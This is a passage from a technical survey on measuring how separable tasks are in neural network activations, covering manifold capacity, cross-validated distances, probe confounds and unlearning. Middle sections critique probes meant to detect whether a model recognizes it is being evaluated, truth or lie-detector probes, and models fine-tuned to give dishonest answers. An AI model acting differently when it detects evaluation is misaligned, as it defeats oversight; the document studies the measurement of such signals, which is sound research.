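For $D = 0$ the clouds are points and the capacity is 2. For $D = 10$ the capacity is 0.095, so a layer of 1,000 dimensions would hold about 95 clouds. Real clouds have a limited radius and fall between these extremes. *Generalized Category Discovery via Token Manifold Capacity Learning* (2025) describes capacity as decreasing with the product of the radius and the square root of the dimension. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) confirmed on artificial Gaussian clouds that capacity falls when either the radius or the dimension grows.

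*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) extends the theory from labels to continuous quantities. In its model of spherical clouds, correlation between the clouds' centres has the same effect as a larger radius, and correlation between their directions of spread has the same effect as a smaller one.

The 46 tasks that Han and colleagues studied would be easily separable in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. By the formula above, even clouds of unlimited extent would be separable with up to 88 dimensions each. Anisotropy lowers this capacity. If the activations effectively occupied only 50 dimensions, 46 clouds of unlimited extent would exceed the capacity even if each had only one dimension.

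Studies of trained language models have mostly applied manifold capacity to categories within a task. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 artificial sentences, each with a sentiment, a topic and an intent. They prompted models to classify one of these and measured the capacity for all three. Example sentences in the prompt raised the capacity for the requested categories. For the other two sets of categories, they raised capacity at early layers but lowered it at late layers, which may mean that distinctions irrelevant to the answer are lost as the model computes it.

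High capacity didn't guarantee accurate answers. With five examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on the examples used, while capacity at the last token barely changed. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the categories were separable even in the failed runs, but the model's output layer wasn't aligned with the directions that separated them.

Capacity can also distinguish between cases in which a probe scores close to 100%. For two clouds, one finds the smallest number of random dimensions, $N^*$, in which a flat boundary still separates them. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define capacity as $\alpha = 2/N^*$ and compute $N^*$ without training a classifier:

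$$N^* = \left\langle \left\|\Pi_{\mathcal V}(t)\right\|^2 \right\rangle_{t} .$$

Here $t$ is a random Gaussian vector, and $\mathcal V$ is the cone of all non-negative combinations of the points after reversing the sign of one class. $\Pi_{\mathcal V}$ maps a vector to the closest point in the cone, and the brackets denote an average over many draws of $t$.

Chun and colleagues gave Ministral 3 8B, a small reasoning model, 256 nested true-or-false expressions to solve step by step. For each step, they grouped the activations by whether its correct result was true or false. Capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, fell close to the random baseline, and rose again when a later step needed the result. Even while capacity was low, a linear probe could recover the result with over 90% accuracy during the next two steps. They suggest that high probe accuracy shows that the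 model has retained a result, while high capacity shows that the result is ready for use.

The measurements fit that interpretation, but they also have a simpler possible explanation. Capacity for the old result would fall if the model began representing other things more strongly, even if the representation of the old result hadn't changed. This is because random dimensions pick up all the variation in the activations, while a trained probe can concentrate on one direction. Only an intervention on the activations could show whether the result was less usable between the peaks.

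Chun and colleagues also stress that $N^*$ has no free parameters, but it does depend on the number of points. With random labels in a large enough space, 256 points give an average $N^*$ of 128 and a capacity of about 0.016, while 512 points give half that capacity. Comparisons between tasks or checkpoints therefore require equal numbers of inputs. The formula also applies only to boundaries through the origin, so shifting both clouds by the same amount can change the result unless one centres the data first.

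## Errors from small samples and from confounds

The measured distance between two tasks can be large even when a model represents them identically. Sampling error can cause this, because researchers estimate centroids and covariances from a few hundred inputs in a space of thousands of dimensions. Confounds can also cause it, because two datasets nearly always differ in more than the task. Collecting more inputs reduces sampling error but does not remove confounds.

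### Why identical tasks look far apart

Suppose both datasets are random samples from the same task, so the true distance between centroids is zero. The two sample averages will still differ slightly in every dimension. Squaring makes these small errors positive, so they add up across thousands of dimensions instead of cancelling.

Let $\hat\mu_A$ be the average of $n$ sampled inputs, $\hat\mu_B$ the average of $m$, and $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ the true covariance matrices. The expected squared error of an average is its cloud's total variance divided by the number of inputs. The errors in the two averages are independent, so

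$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\mu_A-\hat\mu_B\|^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B}{m} .$$

With 4,096 dimensions, a variance of 1 in each and 100 inputs per task, the last two terms add up to 81.9. Two identical tasks therefore appear to be about 9 units apart, the square root of that sum. Repeating the experiment with new samples would give roughly the same distance and wouldn't reveal the error, because the squared distance has a standard deviation of only 1.8. A real shift of 0.1 in every dimension has a squared length of 41, half the bias.

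The bias can also create false patterns. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that the bias varies between pairs of conditions if some are noisier than others. A task with 50 inputs will look further from every other task than one with 500 inputs will. If training makes activations more diffuse, the measured distance grows even when the centroids don't move.

Dividing by the total spread greatly reduces the bias from small samples. With $n$ inputs per task, the bias in $q$ is about $1/n$ in any number of dimensions. Henry's $S$ would be about 0.09 for identical classes with 250 independent texts each, which is small compared with his peak of 1.17.

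$d'$ on the centroid line is much more vulnerable if the same inputs are used to compute the centroids and then projected onto the line. The line then fits the sampling errors, and in the 4,096-dimensional example $d'$ is about 9 for identical tasks, which would imply almost perfect classification. $d'$ would still be about 1 if anisotropy confined the variance to effectively 50 dimensions. Finding the line with half the inputs and projecting the other half removes this bias.

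### Cross-validated distances

Neuroscientists have the same problem with noisy brain recordings, and their solution carries over. Split each task's inputs at random into two halves, compute the difference between centroids in each half, and multiply the two differences together instead of squaring one of them:

$$\hat d^{\,2} = \hat\Delta_1 \cdot \hat\Delta_2 .$$

Each $\hat\Delta$ is the true difference plus an error. The errors come from separate inputs, so their products average out to zero, which leaves $\|\Delta\|^2$. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, prove this for any number of partitions, multiplying the difference from each by the average difference from the others. They first rescale the data by the inverse covariance matrix, so the result, nicknamed "crossnobis", estimates the squared Mahalanobis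 distance.

For identical tasks, crossnobis estimates scatter around zero and about half of them are negative. A true squared distance can't be negative, and *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) notes that the crossnobis distance is not a metric in the mathematical sense. A negative estimate means that the data show no difference between the tasks. Replacing negative values with zero before averaging over samples or layers would bring back the upward bias.

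Splitting the data makes the estimate somewhat less precise. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the estimate for identical tasks has a standard deviation of 2.6. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) shows that the formula equals the average distance between tasks minus the average distance within tasks, using only pairs from different halves. Between-task distances within the same half are equally valid, and adding them lowers the standard deviation to 2.2. Using every pair of individual inputs lowers it to 1.8. The all-pairs version also performed better for Euclidean distance in Caplette and Lippé's simulations.

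For squared Euclidean distance, the all-pairs version is the statistic that Chen and Qin (2010) proposed in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*. It is also the unbiased MMD estimator with the dot product as its kernel. When the centroids coincide, its variance is

$$\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_A^2)}{n(n-1)} + \frac{2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_B^2)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{4\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_A\Sigma_B)}{nm} .$$

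In the example, a squared distance of about 3 would be significant at the 5% level, although the ordinary estimate has a bias of 81.9. The significance test assumes that no small group of directions dominates the variance. Rogue dimensions violate this assumption, so for language models it is safer to set the threshold by shuffling labels.

Cross-validation also assumes that the halves are independent. If prompts from one template, or passages from one document, end up in both halves, the halves share part of their error and the bias returns. Splitting by template or document prevents this. Distances involving the same task remain correlated, as Diedrichsen and colleagues show, so one unrepresentative dataset can make a task look far from several others.

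### Covariance matrices from too few inputs

Crossnobis requires inverting the estimated covariance matrix, which is impossible when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. With 100 inputs for each of two tasks in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,898 directions have an estimated variance of zero, so inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero.

A covariance matrix estimated from only slightly more inputs than dimensions is invertible but unreliable. Suppose 50 dimensions all have a true variance of 1. With 200 inputs, the estimated variances along the principal components range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Inverting the matrix gives too much weight to the directions whose variance is underestimated. For two identical Gaussian tasks with 100 inputs each, the true distance is 0, but the average squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.35 in 50 dimensions and 12.6 in 150, or apparent distances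 of about 1.2 and 3.6.

*Shrinkage* makes the estimate more stable by mixing it with a simpler matrix:

$$C_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,C + \lambda\, v I .$$

Here $v$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Every direction then has a variance of at least $\lambda v$, so the inverse exists. *Covariance matrix estimation in the singular case using regularized Cholesky factor* (2025) explains that this kind of shrinkage keeps the principal components and changes only the variances along them. Large variances decrease towards the average and small ones increase towards it.

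When activations are anisotropic, shrinking towards a scaled identity matrix can hide much of a real separation. In the earlier example of a layer with one rogue dimension and 999 ordinary ones, the true Mahalanobis distance was 6.3. The rogue dimension raises the average variance to 11, so setting $\lambda = 0.1$ doubles the variance of the ordinary dimensions from 1 to 2 and lowers the distance to 4.5. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the distance falls to 2.8. Diedrichsen and colleagues instead shrink towards the matrix's own diagonal, and find that a $\lambda$ of about 0.4 usually works well for brain scans. Their method would keep the distance at 6.3 in this example, but it wouldn't help if the high-variance direction were a mixture of many dimensions.

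More elaborate methods adjust each variance by a different amount. *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) reports that the simple formula captures most of the possible improvement when dimensions far outnumber inputs or the true variances are similar, but hardly helps when inputs are plentiful or the variances are very unequal. Activation datasets often have both too few inputs and very unequal variances, so these findings don't settle which method to use.

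Another option is to project the activations onto their leading principal components, as Ponde and colleagues did with 50, and invert the smaller matrix. However, this discards directions with little variance, even those that separate the tasks well. Suppose the means of two tasks differ by 0.4 along a direction where each task has a standard deviation of 0.1. That direction alone would allow 97.7% accuracy, but its variance in the combined data is only 0.05, so the projection drops it if 50 other directions vary more.

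Both $\lambda$ and the number of components affect the result, so comparisons between layers or checkpoints need a fixed rule for choosing them. For identical tasks, the crossnobis distance stays centred on zero even with a poor covariance estimate. But *Representational models* points out that it estimates the Mahalanobis distance without bias only if the covariance estimate is correct.

### A probe can separate any 200 points

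A linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional layer has 4,096 weights. Fitting it to output exactly 1 or −1 on each of 200 training inputs means solving 200 linear equations with 4,096 unknowns. If the 200 activation vectors are linearly independent, these equations have a solution for every assignment of labels, including random ones.

This is a case of Cover's function-counting theorem, which *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) reviews. Suppose $N$ points in $M$ dimensions are in general position, meaning that any $M$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

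$$C(N,M) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\binom{N-1}{k} .$$

When $N \le M$, this equals $2^N$, the number of possible labellings, so perfect accuracy on the training inputs is no evidence that the model separates two tasks.

Real data may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that fewer labellings are separable when data lie on low-dimensional structures. If 200 activation vectors lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, a flat boundary could separate fewer than one in a trillion random labellings. But activations usually vary slightly in the other directions too, and an unrestricted probe can use that variance. Anisotropy therefore does little to stop a probe from fitting random labels, so the probe should be judged only by its accuracy on new inputs.

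### Shuffled labels and grouped inputs

To estimate the held-out accuracy a probe would reach by chance, a researcher can shuffle the task labels and repeat the whole procedure many times. Each repetition must include every choice that depended on the labels. If the researcher reports accuracy for the best of 40 layers, they should also select the best layer for each shuffle.

The number of shuffles limits how small the $p$-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 shuffles when it probed 32 checkpoints of the small language model Pythia-160M for categories of word meaning. A real score that beats all 20 has a $p$-value of $1/21$, or 0.048. Even with no effect at any checkpoint, one or two of the 32 would be expected to reach this value.

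The study shuffled labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other surface properties. A probe that relies on those properties can do just as well on the shuffled labels, so beating this null value is stronger evidence than beating one from an unrestricted shuffle. An unrestricted shuffle breaks the link between the label and everything else, so it tests only whether the two datasets differ in some way. A probe could easily pass that test by detecting a difference in prompt length.

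Probes can also score well by recognizing particular inputs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses Hewitt and Liang's *control task*, which gives each word a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. For a probe meant to distinguish two tasks, one could give each prompt template a random label and test the probe on new prompts from the same templates. A high score would mean the probe recognizes templates.

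Grouped cross-validation prevents a probe from getting an inflated result by recognizing templates, questions or documents from its training set. It puts all inputs that share a template, question or document into either the training set or the test set.

### Matching the inputs

None of these checks helps if the two datasets differ consistently in something besides the task. The main differences to control are:

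| Confound | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | sums about money, translations about travel | use the same subjects in both tasks |
| Length | ten-word sums, fifty-word passages | match the distributions of length |
| Format | one task is multiple choice | put both tasks in every format |
| Token position | last token is a colon in one task and a question mark in the other | end every prompt identically, and compare similar positions |
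| Source corpus | textbook problems, web pages | draw both tasks from one corpus, or test on a new one |

Format can account for almost all of a probe's apparent success. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognizes an evaluation. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, matched for length. When another model rewrote chat requests in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect.

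Training on both formats for both classes cut the 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the new probe had learned the difference between evaluation and ordinary use, but it may have learned to recognize sources instead. All the conversational evaluation prompts came from one dialogue dataset and all the ordinary requests from another, and she didn't match the two sets on length.

Two datasets may not be matched even if they look alike to a person. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small transformer to distinguish C4 from FineWeb, two collections of filtered web text built in similar ways. It was right 87.4% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Removing line breaks, list markers and other formatting lowered the classifier's accuracy to 72.4%, still well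 above chance. The classifier was trained on 160 million tokens from each collection, so a probe trained on a few hundred inputs would probably do worse.

A simple check for a length confound is to train a classifier on length alone. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) probed a model for signs of specious methodology in sources, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.81. Removing the direction that predicted length reduced the probe's average AUC on new domains from 0.92 to 0.79. The probe therefore used more than length, though removing one linear direction may leave nonlinear traces of it.

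Accuracy doesn't show which of two correlated properties a probe has learned. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviews were positive about the service, using data in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing only the opinion of the food moved the service scores of probes with statistically equivalent AUC by 54% to 83% of the gap between scores for good and bad service. Training on data without the correlation removed most of this effect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a similar problem with truth probes, some of which seem to track how likely an answer is or whether it complies with instructions.

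The most direct way to match inputs is to build them in pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts that made the same request, with one prompt framed as ordinary use and the other as an evaluation. But only the evaluation prompts refer explicitly to a test, so a probe could succeed by detecting those words. To compare addition with multiplication, one could give a model the same pairs of numbers for both tasks. Inputs for addition and translation are harder to match because digits and foreign words are part of what makes the tasks different.

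### A worked case: models trained on wrong answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows how near-perfect separation can be hard to interpret even after many of these checks. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. She trained one copy on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the other on plausible but incorrect answers. Both copies were trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

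She averaged activations over tokens and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's. The AUC reached 1.000 within the first three layers in four models, and 0.9997 at layer 23 in Pythia-1.4B. Probes on the original models, before any fine-tuning, scored between 0.72 and 0.84. Each original model used the same weights to produce both classes of activations, so the correct and incorrect texts must already have been partly distinguishable.

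Several checks showed little sign of error. Shuffled labels gave AUCs of 0.495 to 0.500, and answer length alone gave 0.487 to 0.522, both close to the chance level of 0.5. Keeping all the activations for a question in the same fold lowered the AUC by at most 0.019.

The most important control tested whether fine-tuning leaves a trace regardless of the content. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to the honest-dishonest distinction. A probe told these two copies apart with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Some early scores were inflated because short or templated answers produced identical activation vectors, which ended up in both the training and test sets. The result held after she grouped the duplicates.

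*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) independently supports this. It compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, and the average difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this trace.

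Zolfaghari argues that the trace is largely separate from the honesty signal. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.05 in every model, and removing the trace's direction raised the honesty probe's log-loss (a measure of error that accounts for confidence) by 4% to 23%. But the control direction distinguishes one particular pair of fine-tuned copies. The honest and dishonest copies would have their own trace, possibly in a completely different direction, and removing the control pair's trace would leave it intact. Because the number of copies matters more here than the number of questions, a better test would train several honest and several dishonest copies, then apply the probe to copies left out of its training.

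Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored at least 0.993 in four models, and 0.913 in Pythia-1.4B, on questions from MMLU, a collection of school and university exam questions. A general honesty signal could explain this transfer, but a trace that is present for every input would transfer just as well.

On paraphrases of 106 TruthfulQA questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the surface wording. But the probe also worked on MMLU, where the questions are entirely different, which would be strange if it were so sensitive to wording. The drop may have another cause. Zolfaghari writes in her limitations section that she had lost the original computing environment, and that the copies in the paraphrase test may have used different fine-tuning settings. If the probe had learned a trace specific to the original copies, it could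 fail on the replacements even with the original wording. Testing the original questions on the replacement copies would distinguish these explanations.

The steering test was inconclusive. Zolfaghari added the "dishonest" direction to the honest copy's activations at several strengths and measured how often its answers to 60 questions were wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate was 53% without steering, 80% with steering towards dishonesty and 78% with equally strong steering in the opposite direction. In the other models, the error rates at the two extremes differed by at most 5 percentage points, and each rate had a standard error of about 6.5 points. The added vectors were as long as a typical activation vector or twice as long, and many of the answers she inspected had degenerated into repetition. The automatic scoring compared answers with reference texts, so its results for such output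 mean little.

Even without these problems, the main comparison is between two sets of weights, not between two tasks in one model. The probes on the original models come closest to measuring separability in the sense used here, and they scored far lower. When both tasks run through the same weights, a trace that shifts every activation by the same amount leaves the difference between the tasks' centroids unchanged. Comparing two tasks within each checkpoint therefore avoids that part of the problem, unless the measure depends on the origin, as cosine distance does.

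## Testing whether a separability measure means anything

A measured distance can be free of sampling error and confounds and still be irrelevant to how a model works. Researchers can test its relevance in four ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Method | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Known structure | design tasks with known distances, train a network on them and compare | the measure can find the right order, at least in a small artificial network |
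| Prediction | measure separability, then see whether it predicts how the model responds to an edit | the two go together, perhaps through a common cause |
| Intervention | change the separability and see whether the response changes | separability has an effect, or something that changed with it does |
| Use by the model | check whether the model's own answers depend on the separated information | the separation matters to behaviour, not only to an observer with a probe |

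### Tasks with known distances

Kaarel's post, *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, suggests checking measures on artificial tasks built from parts, so that the designer knows exactly how much any two tasks share.

The tasks are Kaarel's variants of multitask sparse parity, a puzzle from Michaud and colleagues. Each input is a string of control bits and task bits. The control bits are all 0 except for a single 1, whose position specifies the task. The task bits can take any values, and each task is a yes-or-no function of them. The original tasks have no parts in common, so the correct map of them is just a list, but the tasks in Kaarel's variants share parts.

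In one variant, every task passes the task bits through several small layers of logic, and each layer comes in two versions. With three layers, a three-digit code specifies each task, so task 011 uses version 0 of the first layer and version 1 of the other two. The true distance between two tasks is the number of digits in which their codes differ (the Hamming distance). In another variant, the layers branch like a tree, and two tasks share only the layers before their codes first differ.

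| Task | Digits that differ from 011 | Layers shared with 011 in the tree variant |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | 1 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |
| 000 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 |

The eight tasks form 28 pairs, of which 12 differ in one digit, 12 in two and 4 in all three. A researcher would train a network on all eight tasks in equal proportions, measure the separation of every pair at some layer, and calculate the rank correlation between these separations and the true distances. A measure could do well on one variant and badly on the other, because the true distances differ between them. For example, tasks 010 and 111 are equally close to 011 in the first variant, but in the tree variant 010 shares two layers with 011 and 111 shares none.

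The design also removes most confounds, because every task can use exactly the same task bits. Only the control bits have to differ.

Kaarel points out that we can learn something about a measure without running the experiment, by working out what it would give on a plausible network. The accuracy of a probe trained to identify the task would probably fail as a measure of separability. The network needs the information in the control bits until it has chosen its last layer, so for most of the computation a probe could tell any two tasks apart almost perfectly, and all 28 pairs would get the same score. Euclidean distance has the same problem at the input, where every pair of centroids is exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart because the control bits differ in two places and the task bits have the same averages. These scores reflect the task's label and contain no information about the layers it shares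 with other tasks.

In an even harder variant, each task computes the XOR of a chosen subset of the task bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Tasks are more similar the more bits their subsets share. Suppose one task uses bits 1, 2 and 3, a second uses bits 2, 3 and 4, and a third uses bits 5, 6 and 7. If the network writes every answer to the same neuron, that neuron is 1 on half of all random inputs for each task, so the three tasks' point clouds coincide on that neuron. Comparing answers input by input doesn't help, because the XORs of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs. A measure could detect the overlap between the first two tasks only from the intermediate steps, and the network might not use any of the same steps for both.

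That possibility limits what the whole test can show. Kaarel claims only that a network would plausibly learn the intended structure. A network with more neurons than it needs might instead learn eight separate functions. A measure that put all eight tasks equally far apart would then be correct but still fail the test.

Nobody appears to have published results from this test. The nearest equivalent is the experiment by Shai and colleagues described earlier, in which subspace overlap recovered the separation that their theory predicted for five independent factors. But the theory predicted no overlap between any two factors. Kaarel's tasks would test whether a measure can correctly rank different degrees of sharing, which a map of tasks requires.

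### Predicting what is hard to unlearn

Unlearning can be used to test a separability measure on ordinary trained models, since data should be harder to erase when they are entangled with what the model should retain. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) tested whether their entanglement score predicts how hard unlearning is. Higher scores mean more overlap.

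The experiments used image classifiers trained on the standard datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The score doesn't indicate which images to choose for a given level of entanglement, so the researchers used distance from the overall centroid as a proxy. They computed every training image's activation vector at the next-to-last layer, ranked the images from furthest to nearest, and took 3,000 consecutive images for each forget set. The furthest images formed the low-entanglement set, and images further down the ranking formed the medium and high sets. The three sets scored 310, 1,077 and 1,612 in CIFAR-10, and 964, 2,831 and 3,877 in CIFAR-100.

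Zhao and colleagues judged success by comparing the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. They took the absolute difference in accuracy between the two models on the forget set, the retain set and a test set, subtracted each difference from 1, and multiplied the three results. Gaps of 10, 2 and 3 percentage points would give $0.90 \times 0.98 \times 0.97 = 0.86$, and a perfect match would give 1.

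Every unlearning algorithm did worse on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement set. Two algorithms that train the model on wrong labels for the forget set did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a forgotten image and a retained image are close neighbours, forcing a wrong label on one also changes the prediction for the other.

With 3,000 images to forget and 42,000 to retain, a score of 310 means that the squared distance between the centroids was about 0.7% of the sum of the two sets' total variances. At a score of 1,612, it was about 0.14%. By this measure, even the low-entanglement set was barely separated from the retain set, probably because images far from the centre lie in many different directions, so their average is near the centre. By the same formula, 3,000 images chosen at random would typically score around 13,000. The "high" set was therefore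 much less entangled than a random forget set, and the experiment covers only the well-separated end of the scale.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the forget and retain sets was meant to confirm the ranking. In CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.052 to 0.028 as the entanglement score rose, which is consistent with the ranking. In CIFAR-100, it was 0.0189 for all three sets, with differences only in the fifth decimal place. That is almost exactly $\sqrt{1/3000 + 1/42000}$, the value that the biased estimate of MMD gives when the kernel assigns zero similarity to every pair of different images, so that only each image's similarity to itself counts. The kernel's bandwidth was probably far too narrow, so the CIFAR-100 figures provide hardly any support for the ranking.

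A more serious problem is that the sets differ in memorization as well as entanglement. Zhao and colleagues measured memorization as how much more often a model gets an image right when that image is in its training data. Average memorization rose with entanglement, from 0.08 to 0.13 to 0.39 in CIFAR-10 and from 0.16 to 0.22 to 0.32 in CIFAR-100. They found separately that more memorized images are harder for most algorithms to unlearn. They argue that the two factors are distinct because every set contained images across the full range of memorization, but the rise in the average, nearly fivefold in CIFAR-10, could still account for much of the result.

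The two relabelling algorithms are the exception, and they provide the best evidence in the study. They did *better* on more memorized images, so if memorization explained the results, they should have improved as entanglement rose, but they got much worse.

### Replies to the entanglement score

Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024) object in *Position* that averaging the activations may miss entanglement, especially in a model that has not learned its data well. They don't test this, but the score is infinite whenever the centroids coincide, even if the sets don't overlap, as when the forget set forms two tight clusters on either side of the retained data. The tiny centroid distances in the CIFAR-10 experiment suggest that something like this happens in practice. The objection casts doubt on the score as a general measure, but it doesn't overturn the ranking in that experiment, because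 the images were chosen by their distance from the centre and not by the score.

In their own experiments, Rizwan and colleagues used four unlearning algorithms to remove one image at a time from classifiers trained on three image collections. They found no clear relation between how hard an image was to remove and either its distance from the classifier's decision boundary or the density of similar images in the remaining data. The density result fits poorly with the idea of entanglement, because removing an image with many close neighbours should damage predictions on test images, and for three of the four algorithms their difficulty score had an absolute rank correlation of at least 0.97 with that damage. Still, removing one image is a much smaller change than removing 3,000, and they note that methods based on the decision boundary have worked for deleting whole classes.

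The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) compared models trained with ordinary gradient descent and with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that favours weights that can be disturbed with little change in loss. The entanglement score did not consistently show which kind of training left the forget and retain sets more entangled. A measure based on Wasserstein distance showed less entanglement with sharpness-aware training, both before and after unlearning. This agrees with the better unlearning results for those models, but choosing a measure because it produces the expected result does not test whether the measure is valid.

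In language models, the relation between entanglement and behaviour may depend on the unlearning algorithm. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored prompts for entanglement and used the scores to try to predict which prompts would still draw out supposedly forgotten knowledge, across four models and two subjects, Harry Potter and US senators. The correlation between entanglement and the model's behaviour weakened under one unlearning algorithm and reversed under the other, which disrupts the model's representations more deeply. The study also changed a prompt's entanglement score directly and treated the outcome as evidence of causation. However, the score describes a prompt, not the separation between two point clouds, and rewriting a prompt probably changes other things about it.

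Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, abandon distances between activations altogether. They estimate how hard an example will be to forget from its circuit, the set of connections inside the model that contribute most to its prediction. They first search for examples that an unlearning procedure forgets easily and others that it fails to forget, and extract a reference circuit for each group. A new example's score depends on how similar its circuit is to the easy reference ($s_E$) and to the hard one ($s_H$):

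$$\mathrm{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)} .$$

An example with $s_E = 0.8$ and $s_H = 0.4$ scores $0.2/(0.2+0.6) = 0.25$, so it is fairly easy. A score of 1 would mean its circuit matches the hard reference exactly.

The score was tested on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model must forget facts about invented authors. Averaged over four unlearning methods, effectiveness was 57.8 on the benchmark's usual forget set, 43.7 on a hard set of high-scoring examples and 61.1 on an easy set of low-scoring ones. Performance on retained facts fell by 2.4 points with the hard set and rose by 1.3 with the easy one. Hard examples relied on longer paths closer to the model's output.

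These differences are larger and cleaner than those in the correlational evidence for the entanglement score, but they bear on a different question. Cheng and colleagues' score requires running an unlearning procedure to find the reference examples, so it succeeds partly by recognizing examples similar to those already found difficult. The choice of procedure matters somewhat, since scores based on two different unlearning losses had a correlation of 0.76. The formula also doesn't use the retained data. Cheng and colleagues infer that hard examples are more entangled with the rest of the model because removing them does more damage, but they don't measure the entanglement.

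### Changing the separation before unlearning

Apart from the comparison of training methods in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, this evidence comes from experiments that varied the data or the unlearning algorithm but not the model. This is a weakness because forget sets that differ in how entangled they are with the retained data also differ in other ways, which could affect the results. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and trained models that differed in how entangled their representations were.

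They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. The subject to forget was biology, about 3.7% of the training text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" group, and everything else was to be retained.

Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from the rest using Selective Gradient Masking, a training method that reserves a small part of the network for one subject. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. When the model trains on a biology article, the method updates only the reserved part. For a random tenth of the other articles, it switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Training on the remaining articles updates the whole network. The method was originally designed to delete the reserved part afterwards, but they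 left it in place because they wanted only the separation.

The six models received this treatment for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. To check the result, the researchers sampled 1,024 test passages for each pair of subject groups. They averaged the final layer's activations over the tokens of each passage and scaled each average to length 1. They then compared the resulting point clouds using the entanglement score, MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance. They avoided two common errors by using the unbiased estimate of MMD, summed over five bandwidths, and the same 512 random directions for every sliced Wasserstein distance.

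All three measures showed biology separating further from the retained text as the treatment lasted longer. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, which split the models into three that were more entangled and three that were less so. Every model processed the same kinds of passage, so differences in vocabulary or length between biology and other articles can't explain why the separation varied between models.

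The comparison between retained and adjacent text was a control. The training treated these two groups identically, so their separation should have stayed about the same. But it grew by a quarter to a third as much, on a logarithmic scale, as the separation between biology and retained text. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that articles on medicine or chemistry contain unlabelled biology, which the training drew towards the reserved part. Biology and adjacent text separated about two-thirds as much as biology and retained text, which fits that explanation. It's also possible that the method spreads all subjects apart a little.

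They then applied three unlearning algorithms to every model:

- Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) raises the model's loss on biology text and lowers it on retained text, concentrating on the biology tokens that the model predicts most confidently.
- Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR) trains on retained text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values.
- RMU pushes a middle layer's activations for biology text in random directions and holds its activations for retained text in place.

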